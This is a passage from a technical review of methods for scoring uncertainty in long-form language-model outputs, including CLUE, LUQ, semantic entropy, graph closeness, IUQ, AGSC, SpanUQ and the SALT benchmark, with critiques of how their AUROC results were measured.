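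The number of samples also affects the scale. Every concept comes from one of the samples, so at least one sample should support it. If the other samples each score 0.01, a concept that appears only once gets the highest possible uncertainty, which is 3.69 with five samples and 4.38 with twenty. A threshold for flagging doubtful ideas therefore has to be reset whenever the number of samples changes.

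Very low entailment scores produce uncertainty scores like those in the Apple example. If one of five samples supports the idea about the garage with a score of 0.99, the other four must have scores of about 0.004 to give 4.411. The Cupertino score of 3.554 doesn't show how many samples support the idea, because it could come from one supporting sample and four scores of about 0.012, or from two supporting samples and three scores of about 0.003.

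Converting the scores back into probabilities doesn't solve this problem. Raising e to the power of −U gives the geometric mean of the entailment scores, which is 0.16 for the year 1904. That is far below the 60% of samples that support the year, and it isn't the probability that the year is correct. The ranking of the concepts is easier to use than their uncertainty scores.

### The error-detection experiments

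Wang and colleagues tested CLUE as an error detector on three question-answering datasets. (They also use the scores to measure the diversity of stories, where high uncertainty can be desirable.)

One of the CLUE paper's tests measures how each concept's uncertainty correlates with its support in relevant, less relevant and irrelevant answers. If CLUE works, concepts with strong support in a relevant answer should have low uncertainty, and support in an irrelevant answer should be much less related to uncertainty. The comparison can show whether the scores reflect the subject of the question, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect truth, because a relevant answer may omit a true fact and a false statement may be on the same subject as the answer.

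The main test compares AUROCs for detecting erroneous concepts. The baseline is a sequence-level score.

| | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Sequence-level baseline | 0.661 | 0.712 | 0.761 |
| Difference | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.106 |

The 21% improvement that Wang and colleagues highlight is the difference in percentage points on the first dataset. The average difference over all three datasets is about 16 points, and the smallest is half the highlighted 21. CLUE's results vary by only 0.014 across the datasets, so nearly all the variation in its lead comes from the baseline's results.

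A sequence-level score can't rank the ideas inside one sentence, because it gives the whole sentence a single value. In the sentence about the Tarnvik Bridge, Norway, 1904 and Berg would all tie, so the AUROC within that sentence would be 0.5, however well the score separates good sentences from bad ones. This partly explains CLUE's lead. Scoring each idea separately helps someone find the wrong detail, but CLUE's lead doesn't show that it is better at deciding whether a whole answer is reliable.

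### What "macro AUROC" compares

The figures in the table are macro AUROCs. A macro average usually gives each group equal weight, which here would mean calculating an AUROC for each question and averaging the results. For a micro average, the researcher would pool the concepts from all the questions and calculate a single AUROC.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) say in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that they follow Wang and colleagues' terminology, but they use "macro" for the pooled version and "micro" for comparisons within one output. Anyone comparing the two papers has to check which calculation produced each figure.

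AUROC can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed within each question or over the pooled concepts from all questions. Suppose an easy question yields nine correct concepts and one error, and a hard question yields one correct concept and nine errors. Every concept from the hard question has higher uncertainty than every concept from the easy one, but within each question, every error has lower uncertainty than every correct concept. The AUROC is then 0 for each question. In the pooled data, the nine errors from the hard question rank above the nine correct concepts from the easy one, which gives 81 correctly ranked pairs out of 100. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.81, even though the score would mislead anyone looking for the errors in either answer.

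### One classifier as method, judge and baseline

The experiment's most serious weakness is that the same entailment model produces CLUE's scores, the baseline's scores, and the labels marking which concepts are errors.

Santilli and colleagues have shown mathematically that mistakes in the labels systematically raise or lower an uncertainty score's AUROC if they are correlated with the score. Random mistakes that are unrelated to the score make the measured AUROC noisy and may move it towards 0.5, but they don't favour any method.

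Suppose all five samples and the reference answer support four true concepts, two in plain words and two in technical terms that the classifier fails to recognize. The classifier gives the technical concepts low entailment scores against the samples, so CLUE assigns them high uncertainty. The classifier also gives them low scores against the reference answer, so the experiment labels them as errors. CLUE then gets a perfect AUROC of 1, although the model made no errors and its samples agreed.

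Nobody knows how often this happened in the 2024 experiments. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one language model for both the uncertainty score and the labels could inflate results, though they say the effect is limited if the model seldom makes mistakes. The baseline could also benefit from shared mistakes, but probably less than CLUE does, because the baseline tests whole sentences. If the classifier has trouble with a particular phrase, that directly affects both CLUE's score and the label for that phrase.

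Wang and colleagues also report results for different label thresholds, which are the minimum entailment scores for a concept to count as correct. This is a useful check because any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it cannot remove the shared mistakes, since the same classifier produces the scores at every threshold.

Amit and colleagues avoid such problems by using tasks with only one correct output. In one, a model multiplies two matrices, and a program compares every number in the result with the right one. If the correct entry is 135, −135 is wrong, and no classifier has to decide whether the two are similar enough. Their benchmark covers logic, mathematics, code, translation and finding words in a text, but it mainly tests scores from token probabilities, so it doesn't provide an independent result for CLUE. Ideas in ordinary prose are harder to mark automatically, but human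 labels for a few hundred concepts would show how much of CLUE's lead remains without the shared classifier.

### The human study

Wang and colleagues also compared the scores with human judgements, which don't depend on the entailment model. CLUE predicted the judgements with an accuracy of 0.91, against 0.58 for the sequence-level method.

However, the raters judged whether ideas were relevant to the question, not whether they were true. If someone asks who designed the Tarnvik Bridge, "design by Berg" is highly relevant even if Berg had nothing to do with it. An accuracy of 0.91 is good evidence that CLUE's scores help to separate relevant ideas from irrelevant ones, but it provides little evidence about whether they can detect a plausible false name, which is the kind of error a user is least likely to notice.

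The comparison with the sequence-level method is also uneven, because the raters compared concepts for CLUE and longer pieces of text for the baseline. A short off-topic phrase is easy to recognize, but two full answers to the same question may both be mostly relevant. The raters then have little basis for preferring one, and no score can predict an arbitrary preference well. The 33-point gap therefore reflects both the quality of the scores and the difficulty of the judgements. A fairer study would give the raters one set of concepts, ask which are true, and use both methods to predict the answers.

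## Uncertainty about a single claim or span

A claim such as "Apple dates from 1976" states something that people can judge true or false, unlike the concept "establishment in 1976", which is only a phrase. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines a span as a continuous piece of the output text that carries one unit of meaning and has its own uncertainty. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901" contains the spans "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901". Only "1901" is wrong, because Curie won her physics prize in 1903.

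Each unit makes a different check easier. Concepts are easy to pool across samples, so a user can see alternatives missing from the output under test, such as 1911 for the opening of the Tarnvik Bridge. Claims are the easiest to look up because each one names its subject. For example, the sentence "She won it in 1901" becomes the claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in 1901". Spans are the easiest to find and correct because software can highlight them in the text. But a span such as "1901" is neither true nor false outside its sentence, so even SpanUQ needs a claim for each span to decide what the samples have to agree on.

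### Support from each sample

The simplest way to score a claim c is to measure how strongly each of m samples supports it and take the average:

confidence(c) = (e(s₁, c) + … + e(s_m, c)) / m,

where e(sⱼ, c) is the entailment score with sample j as the premise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, use this average for long texts and leave out the neutral class, as SelfCheckGPT does. The basic version of LUQ scores sentences. A variant called LUQ-Atomic first has ChatGPT split the text into claims.

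LUQ's choice of the entailment probability over the contradiction probability makes no difference, because the two add up to one when the neutral class is left out. Zhang and colleagues say they chose entailment because a sample that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. For a single output, LUQ's sentence scores are SelfCheckGPT's entailment scores subtracted from 1. LUQ's new step is to treat every sample in turn as the output under test and average the results into one uncertainty score for the prompt.

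CLUE, a method in the same family, also has an entailment model compare each idea with each sample. Unlike LUQ-Atomic, it merges the ideas from all the samples into one list and averages the negative logarithms of the scores instead of the scores. In the bridge example, LUQ-Atomic would check sample 1's claim about 1904 against the other four samples. Two of them support it, so the claim's confidence would be about 0.5. CLUE gives 1904 a score of 1.85, which is harder to interpret, but its list also includes the conflicting date, 1911.

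Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on six models' biographies of 500 people. They measured accuracy with FActScore, a tool that splits a biography into small facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. The table shows how each uncertainty score correlates with this share.

| Model | LUQ | SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.604 | −0.531 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.713 | −0.651 | – |
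| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −0.851 | −0.845 | – |
| Yi-34B | −0.738 | −0.703 | −0.558 |
| Tulu-2-70B | −0.776 | −0.756 | −0.505 |
| Vicuna-33B | −0.718 | −0.668 | −0.586 |

LUQ probably does slightly better than SelfCheckGPT because it averages over every sample, which makes its score less dependent on one output. The result may be weaker for GPT-4 because its answers varied less in quality. The model refused 13% of the prompts and was mostly accurate on the rest.

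These correlations compare whole biographies, so they show that LUQ can identify which biographies contain more errors, but not whether it can find the errors inside one. Identifying the less accurate biographies is enough for deciding when to withhold an answer. When GPT-3.5 withheld the 15% of biographies with the highest uncertainty, the average share of correct facts in the rest rose from 68.3% to 75.0%.

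In another test, for each person, a program chose the least uncertain biography from those written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Yi-34B. This raised the average accuracy from 72.1% for GPT-4 alone to 76.6%. Refusals counted as zero accuracy, though, so part of the gain must come from the other models answering where GPT-4 had refused.

### The closest match in each sample

Entailment models can struggle with long premises. LUQ-Pair, another variant by Zhang and colleagues, therefore splits the samples too and compares a sentence with each sentence of a sample separately. Only the best match counts. Bouchard and colleagues extend this to claims. If Uⱼ is the set of units in sample j, the score is

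confidence(c) = (max e(u, c) over u in U₁ + … + max e(u, c) over u in U_m) / m.

Taking the maximum can hide a contradiction. Suppose the claim is "Berg designed the bridge". In sample 2, the unit "Dahl designed the bridge" contradicts it and gets a score of 0.01. The unit "The bridge is in Norway" is irrelevant to who designed it, but without the neutral class it could still score 0.8, like the irrelevant sample in the CLUE example. The maximum is then 0.8, so a statement about the bridge's location counts as strong support for the claim. Using the ordinary entailment probability, which was only 0.04 in the CLUE example, would avoid this problem.

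Bouchard and colleagues also allow similarity measures in place of entailment, which is reasonable here because the two texts are about the same length. But a similarity measure could pair the right statements and still miss that they name different designers. BERTScore has the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT.

### Fresh answers to a question about the claim

Both methods depend on what the samples happen to mention. If only one of five paragraphs about the bridge names a designer, the other four contain no evidence about Berg. Farquhar and colleagues noticed this problem when they considered regenerating each sentence of a biography. One new version of a sentence might describe the person's family and another their profession, so the variation would come from the choice of topic, not from uncertainty about the facts.

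Their version of semantic entropy for long answers fixes the topic with a question. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the output into claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer, such as "Who designed the Tarnvik Bridge?"
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The method groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and calculates the discrete semantic entropy of the groups.

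If there are K questions about a claim, its uncertainty is the average

U(c) = (SE(q₁) + … + SE(q_K)) / K.

Suppose the fresh answers about the designer are Dahl, Holm and Lund. With Berg, they form four groups, so the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, the highest possible value for four items. If the fresh answers about the year are 1904, 1904 and 1911, three of the four items agree and the entropy is 0.56. If every answer about the country is Norway, the entropy is 0.

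Entropy measures disagreement regardless of whether the claim is in the majority or the minority. If all three fresh answers name Dahl, they all contradict the claim, the items split three to one, and the entropy is 0.56. If two fresh answers name Berg and one names Dahl, they mostly support the claim, but the entropy is still 0.56.

Bouchard and colleagues generalize the method by measuring how well one fresh answer agrees with the others. Their formula doesn't include the original claim, so if every fresh answer named Dahl, it would still give the claim about Berg full confidence.

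To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies, averaging 442 characters, of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but no extensive biography online. They extracted 150 claims and labelled each one true or false by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two alternatives. One asked the model whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other was a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. P(True) did slightly better on one measure, the accuracy of the claims that remained after the most doubtful 20% were discarded.

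The test is small, and it provides less evidence than 150 independent claims would because claims about the same person probably tend to be right or wrong together. It also has no baseline that compares claims with sampled biographies, a comparison Bouchard and colleagues made later.

### Claims and samples as a graph

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), study how claims are connected through sampled outputs. They generate several outputs, use a language model to split some of them into claims, and merge the claims that repeat one another. They then use the model to check every claim against every output, and build a graph whose only links connect each claim to the outputs that support it.

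The number of links a claim has is its degree. Dividing the degree by the number of outputs gives the share that support the claim, which is the average from the first family with yes-or-no judgements. Jiang and colleagues argue that other measures of a claim's position, known as centrality measures, could use more of the information in the graph. The best in their tests was closeness. In a graph with V nodes, all connected to one another directly or indirectly, it is

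closeness(c) = (V − 1) / (sum of the distances from c to all other nodes),

where a distance is the number of links on the shortest path. The bridge graph has 13 nodes, five samples and eight claims.

| Claim | Links to samples | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 | 19 | 0.63 |
| 1904 | 3 | 29 | 0.41 |
| 1911 | 2 | 33 | 0.36 |
| Each designer | 1 | 37 | 0.32 |

In this example, closeness ranks the claims in the same order as the number of links does, because every sample supports Norway and so any two samples are connected through that claim. Any claim is one step from the samples that support it and three steps from the other samples. It is two steps from the claims that share a sample with it and four steps from the other claims.

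Sampled biographies of the same person often all share a basic claim, such as the person's nationality. When all the samples share a claim, two claims with equal support can differ in closeness only if one appears alongside more claims than the other. A rare claim from a long, detailed sample will therefore usually score higher than an equally rare claim from a short one. This helps to find errors only if detailed samples are more accurate.

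Jiang and colleagues report that closeness improved the AUC-PR by an average of 6.8% over existing methods on long answers from two datasets. The gain is relative, so an AUC-PR of 0.60 would rise to about 0.64. They also use the closeness scores to build a new answer from the most reliable claims.

### Mistakes that later claims inherit

A model writes each token to fit the text before it, so one early mistake can shape the rest of the output. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a person's profession wrong and then invented a career to match. Several samples contained similar false stories. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the answers varied, which revealed the model's uncertainty.

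Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification combines the support a claim gets from sampled outputs with the model's answers to new questions about it. The method draws five long outputs and splits them into claims. The model then writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times without seeing the original output. Asking several questions helps because the splitting is imperfect. For example, one "claim" in the paper gives both the year and the place of a person's birth, so it keeps some of the information entanglement that splitting should remove.

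The same model next estimates what percentage of the fresh answers contradict the claim or any claim before it. The claim's faithfulness, F, is 1 minus the average of these estimates. A weight W then carries doubts forward to later claims:

W(cᵢ) = (1 − F(cᵢ)) + (1 − F(cᵢ₋₁)) × e^(−λ) + (1 − F(cᵢ₋₂)) × e^(−2λ) + …

Suppose λ is 0.69, so the effect halves at each step. If the fresh answers completely contradict the first claim, its weight rises by 1, the second claim's by 0.5 and the third's by 0.25.

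The paper then defines the uncertainty as U(cᵢ) = S(cᵢ) × W(cᵢ), where S is the share of samples that support the claim. This is almost certainly a misprint, because if two claims had the same W, the one with more support would get the higher uncertainty. The experiments probably used a formula in which support lowers the uncertainty, since the published AUROCs would otherwise be hard to explain.

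Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and on 50 subjects from LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics. GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia articles. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models, or over five for perplexity, which has no result for GPT-4o.

| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the claim's tokens | 0.620 | 0.552 |
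| Token entropy of the fresh answers | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

IUQ had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by at most 0.033. The simple share of supporting samples accounts for most of IUQ's performance, and closeness improves on that share only for the biographies.

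Most of IUQ's gain comes from the questions rather than from carrying doubts forward. For four of the models, the average AUROC on biographies was 0.825 with sample support alone, 0.849 with the questions and 0.856 with the full method. The questions revealed less on LongFact, where the fresh answers seldom contradicted the claims. The five models listed had average faithfulness between 0.91 and 0.97 on LongFact, compared with 0.68 to 0.93 on the biographies.

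The questions also make the method use many tokens. For 485 outputs, GPT-4o produced 9,035 claims, 20,387 questions and 61,161 answers. IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method.

### Details that the other samples leave out

Splitting every sentence into claims takes time, and many sentences may be neutral towards the other samples. *AGSC* uses the neutral class to decide which sentences to split. For each sentence, it averages the three entailment probabilities over the other samples. If entailment or contradiction has the highest average, the method scores the sentence whole. If neutral has the highest, it calculates the gap

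Δ = |average entailment − average contradiction|.

If Δ is above 0.1, a language model splits the sentence into small facts, and the method scores each one. Otherwise, the method skips the sentence.

If "The bridge carries a railway" averages 0.04 for both entailment and contradiction, the gap is zero and the method treats the sentence as irrelevant. If the averages were 0.25 and 0.05, the gap would be 0.20 and the method would split the sentence, assuming that the samples are relevant to part of it.

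The skipping rule can leave invented details out of the score. If the model invented the railway, the other samples may well not mention one, so the rule would skip that claim. This may do little harm when the aim is to rate a whole text, as it is in AGSC, but a reader who wants a warning beside each doubtful claim would get none for the railway.

AGSC also sorts the units into themes, such as a person's childhood and career, to give minor themes less influence. A unit can belong partly to several themes. Let γ(h, k) be the share of unit h in theme k, so that the shares of each unit add up to 1. The size of a theme and its uncertainty are

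M_k = sum of γ(h, k) over all units h,

U_k = (sum of γ(h, k) × U(h) over all units h) / M_k.

The final score is the average of the U_k, with each theme weighted by its size M_k. Multiplying U_k by M_k cancels the division in the second formula, so the score is the sum of all the U(h) divided by the number of units. This is a plain average, and the themes have no effect on it.

The paper nevertheless reports that removing the themes weakened the correlation with accuracy from −0.370 to −0.204 for GPT-4.1-mini on LongFact. The published formulas cannot produce this difference, so the software presumably weights the themes differently.

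The experiments covered 500 biographies and 380 LongFact prompts, with five outputs for each. As in the LUQ experiment, the table shows correlations between uncertainty and the share of correct facts.

| Texts and model | AGSC | LUQ-Atomic | LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.708 | −0.572 | −0.548 |
| Biographies, Qwen2.5 32B | −0.645 | −0.517 | −0.328 |
| Biographies, Llama 3 70B | −0.339 | −0.239 | −0.322 |
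| LongFact, GPT-4.1-mini | −0.370 | −0.327 | −0.204 |
| LongFact, Qwen2.5 32B | −0.291 | −0.255 | −0.175 |
| LongFact, Llama 3 70B | −0.175 | −0.128 | −0.042 |

AGSC beat both versions of LUQ in every row and took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic. Deciding sentence by sentence seems to matter a great deal, since without that step the correlation for GPT-4.1-mini's biographies weakened from −0.708 to −0.512. All three methods did poorly on LongFact with Llama 3, since a correlation of −0.175 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

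The choice of entailment model had a smaller effect. On GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, CLUE's classifier, *bart-large-mnli*, gave −0.668, and GPT-5 in its place gave −0.735.

### Predicting the disagreement from one output

The methods described so far generate several outputs for every prompt, and some add questions for every claim. SpanUQ does this work only once, during training. It trains a probe, a small network with about 25 million parameters, to predict from the language model's internal states how much the model's sampled outputs would disagree. After training, the probe can estimate uncertainty from a single output.

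To create the training data, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had Qwen3 14B answer 20,000 prompts at temperature 0 and drew 20 more samples for each at temperature 1. Claude Opus 4.6 split the first answer into claims, marked the span that expresses each one, and judged whether each sample supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label for a span is

u = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples).

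With the other four bridge sentences as the samples, "Norway" gets 0, "1904" gets 0.5 and "Berg" gets 1. Samples that don't mention a claim don't affect its label, which avoids guessing what an omission means. But a claim can get a label of 1 even if only one sample contradicts it and the other 19 don't mention it. The researchers removed the roughly 6% of spans that no sample mentioned, since these had no label. Some of these spans may have been details that the model made up in only one answer.

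The probe reads three of the model's 40 layers and finds the spans and their scores together. Its design comes from DETR, a system for locating objects in images. The paper also describes CLUE as DETR-style, but CLUE gets its concepts by prompting a language model. The probe found 97% of the labelled spans, though an overlap of 30% was enough to count as a match.

SpanUQ's headline AUROC of 0.939 measures how well it predicts whether u is at least 0.5, and u measures disagreement between samples, not error. The paper also includes a test against the truth, for which five annotators checked 2,000 spans against outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. The last column shows the share of errors that remains after discarding the 20% of spans with the highest uncertainty.

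| Method | AUROC for sample disagreement | Errors left after discarding 20% |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 10.5% |
| Simpler probe, given the correct spans | 0.881 | 12.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 15.2% |

SpanUQ leads on both measures. About half of the spans it discarded were wrong, and they contained 55% of all the errors. SelfCheckGPT is far ahead of token entropy in the first column and slightly behind it in the second. The test in the first column favours SelfCheckGPT because the labels, like SelfCheckGPT's scores, come from comparing samples.

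SelfCheckGPT was also at a disadvantage in both tests, because the researchers gave every span in an answer the same score, although the method can score sentences separately. They didn't test LUQ-Atomic or any other method that checks each claim against sampled answers, so the results don't show how much accuracy the probe loses by not sampling.

The probe adds less than 3% to the time needed to generate an answer. However, it needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface, and each model needs its own probe. Creating the labels for one model took about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 in Claude fees. The average AUROC across five training runs for Qwen3 14B was 0.930, slightly below the headline figure.

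## Whether smaller units find errors better, and how their scores combine

The experiments described so far don't settle whether splitting an output makes its errors easier to find. Wang and colleagues found a large advantage for concepts over whole sequences, but their main test used the same entailment model to produce both the scores and the labels. In 2026, Bouchard and colleagues ran a broader comparison, scoring both the sentences and the claims of the same outputs.

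The experiment used 500 prompts asking for biographies and 400 asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For every prompt, each of five models wrote one output to be tested and ten other samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the outputs into claims, then judged each claim and each sentence against the Wikipedia article on the subject. A typical output had about five sentences and 25 claims. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method.

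| Outputs and model | Claims checked against samples | Claims in a graph | Questions about claims | Best sentence-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.678 |
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.694 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.652 |
| Biographies, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.716 |
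| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| Science and geography, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 | 0.626 |

The best claim-level AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, and no sentence-level method exceeded 0.716. Claim-level AUROC was higher in all ten rows, by 0.077 on average.

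The simplest claim-level method, which averages the probability that each sample entails the claim, did about as well as the graph method. The graph method scored higher in eight rows, but never by more than 0.009. Even this small lead may be luck, because each of its scores is the best of five centrality measures, picked after the results were known.

Asking the model new questions about each claim worked poorly. Bouchard and colleagues explain the problem using the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give different answers without making a mistake. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer, but the wording reveals it. A sentence that lists all her professions is easier to turn into a good question, and questions about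 sentences had a higher AUROC than questions about claims in seven of the ten rows.

Their scoring formula ignores the original claim, which is probably another reason the questions didn't help. Fan and colleagues compared the answers with the claim, and in their experiments questions did help.

### Why AUROCs for different units are hard to compare

AUROCs for claims and for sentences use different sets of items. Across the ten rows, 65% to 79% of the claims were correct but only 35% to 58% of the sentences, since one false detail makes a whole sentence false. AUROC depends on which items are included, though not directly on the share that are correct, and splitting sentences adds many items that are easy to get right.

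Suppose a false claim has an uncertainty of 0.5 and three true claims have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The false claim ranks above only one of the three, so the AUROC is 0.33. If the splitting step also produces six trivial true claims, such as "The Tarnvik Bridge is a bridge", each with an uncertainty of 0, the false claim ranks above seven of nine. The AUROC rises to 0.78, even though the uncertainty score separates the false claim from the original three no better than before.

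This study's splitting instructions encourage such claims. Their example splits one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. One is that he was the Command Module Pilot, the next adds that this was for the Apollo 11 mission, and the last adds the year 1969. If the year were wrong, seven of the eight claims would still be true.

The claim labels are also more reliable. When GPT-4o regraded a selection of the items, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of the claims but only 82% to 85% of the sentences. Amit and colleagues worked out that if a share e of the labels is wrong at random, a true AUROC of A moves towards 0.5 by about e × (2A − 1). Even if Gemini was wrong in every disagreement, a true AUROC of 0.77 would fall to about 0.72 for claims and 0.68 for sentences. Noisier labels could therefore explain at most about half of the average gap.

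Bouchard and colleagues also removed subjective claims before the test but kept all the sentences. A fairer comparison would use the same items for both methods, for example by giving each claim the score of its sentence and measuring how much the AUROC over claims falls. The study doesn't include such a test, so its results are good evidence that claim scores are useful, but weaker evidence about how much splitting itself contributes.

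The splitting step was accurate in this study. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the output, 13 that made no sense on their own, and three missing claims. But even an accurate split can change what a text seems to mean. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle contradictory documents, warns that a statement with exceptions may score differently when kept as one qualified claim than when split into several simple ones. For example, "The bridge is open except in winter" could become "The bridge is open", which is false in winter.

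### Removing the doubtful claims

Claim scores can also improve an output. Jiang and colleagues introduced uncertainty-aware decoding, in which a program drops every claim whose confidence is below a threshold and a language model writes a new text from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining claims were at different thresholds. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, dropping the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90.

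Out of 100 claims, 72 are true before filtering. The filter keeps 50, of which about 45 are true, so it removes about 23 of the 28 false claims and 27 of the 72 true ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the reader needs the lost information. The new text also doesn't show the uncertainty that led to the cuts, and Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust its remaining errors more. Their software therefore also returns the original output and the score of every claim.

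A user has to choose the threshold before knowing which claims are true. To see whether a threshold works on new material, the study tuned one for Llama 4 on each dataset and tested it on the other. It measured F1, which balances the share of accepted claims that are true against the share of true claims that the filter accepts. On the biographies, the threshold tuned on biographies achieved 0.840, and the one tuned on the other dataset achieved 0.812.

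Because 68.6% of the claims were true, accepting all of them would give an F1 of about 0.814. The borrowed threshold did no better on F1, although Bouchard and colleagues conclude that thresholds transfer well.

### SALT: exact answers and weak separation

Results on SALT, a benchmark by Amit and colleagues whose tasks each have only one correct output, suggest the opposite. The smallest units, called atoms, are items such as one number in a matrix. A line is a larger group, such as a row. The six main tasks contain almost 55,000 atoms, and the study tested more than 50 models.

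Confidence scores separated correct from incorrect lines significantly better than they did correct from incorrect atoms. When Amit and colleagues compared only atoms from the same output, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, so the scores were often little help in finding the error inside an answer. The gap between atoms and lines was small for replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, and much larger for listing all the words of one kind in a text.

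In SALT, models were more accurate near the beginning of an output, and once 15% of the preceding atoms were wrong, only about half of the following ones were correct. This pattern alone doesn't prove that early mistakes cause later ones, because a hard problem could produce both.

Amit and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on the DNA task, where the right letter at one position never depends on the letters written before it. They replaced some of the correct letters a model had already written with wrong ones, or corrected some of its mistakes, and had the model write the next letter again. Averaged over the different amounts of editing, added mistakes lowered the chance that the next letter was correct by 23 percentage points, while corrections raised it by 12. The accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten letters.

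Longer answers also had lower accuracy, even when the share of earlier mistakes was held constant. About 95% of this decline came within the first 67 letters. The researchers did not assign lengths at random, so this is only an association.

This spread of errors is a problem for token probabilities because the model calculates them taking the text so far as given. After an error, a model may be very confident about a letter that fits the mistaken pattern.

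Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at ranking. How much worse is unclear, because the SALT paper's main text reports a 23.3% drop in AUROC, while an appendix reports median drops of about 5% for models trained to reason, 2% for ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, and 12% for reasoning models also prompted that way.

The loss may occur because the scores cover only the final answer. If a model has already worked out a wrong number in its reasoning, it can copy that number into the answer with a probability close to 1. Comparing samples may avoid this problem, because a separate run can reach a different number. The two Gemini models in the study by Bouchard and colleagues reason by default, and their claim-level AUROCs were in the same range as those of the other models.

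### What could reconcile the two results

Bouchard and colleagues compared samples, while Amit and colleagues used token probabilities and the models' stated confidence. Splitting the output directly helps when comparing samples, because it removes the information entanglement. Token probabilities already apply to very small pieces of text, and combining them over a line can strengthen a weak signal if the errors occur together.

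Suppose that an incorrect number raises an uncertainty score by 1 on average, and that random noise in the score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The AUROC for single numbers is then 0.64. Now add up the scores in rows of four numbers, with independent noise:

| Incorrect numbers in each faulty row | Average rise in the row's score | Standard deviation of the noise | AUROC for rows |
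|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 4 | 0.76 |
| One | 1 | 4 | 0.57 |

Rows are easier to judge than single numbers if errors tend to affect whole rows, and harder if errors are isolated. The spread of errors in SALT makes whole-row errors the more likely case there.

SALT's strict marking may also contribute. It compares each generated atom with the correct atom in the same position. If a model leaves out one word from a list, every later word is in the wrong position and counts as an error, even though high confidence in it was justified. When Amit and colleagues used an algorithm to realign the answers, more atoms counted as correct, especially in the logic task.

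A third benchmark, *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), helps separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the task. *MUCH* scored small parts of short factual answers with methods based on token probabilities. Four small models wrote 4,873 answers in English, French, Spanish and German. A simple program split these into 20,751 units, starting a new one at punctuation marks and at common words such as "the". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then judged each unit with the help of a Wikipedia page. The researchers removed every answer on which the two judges disagreed, about a quarter of the total, which probably left the easier cases.

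| | Bouchard and colleagues | Amit and colleagues | Dentan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Biographies, science and geography | Exact tasks such as multiplying matrices | Factual questions |
| Smallest unit | A complete statement | A number, letter or word | A few words of the answer |
| Evidence | Mainly agreement between samples | Token probabilities and stated confidence | Token probabilities |
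| Labels | One language model | Exact | Two language models that agree |
| AUROC for the smallest units | 0.67 to 0.80 (best method) | Often 0.45 to 0.70 within one output | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Token probabilities can therefore separate true from false at a fine scale, at least in short factual answers. This suggests that SALT's weak results come partly from its tasks. The comparison is rough because Bouchard and colleagues and Dentan and colleagues appear to have pooled units from many outputs. Pooling can raise an AUROC, and SALT's range of 0.45 to 0.70 does not have this advantage.

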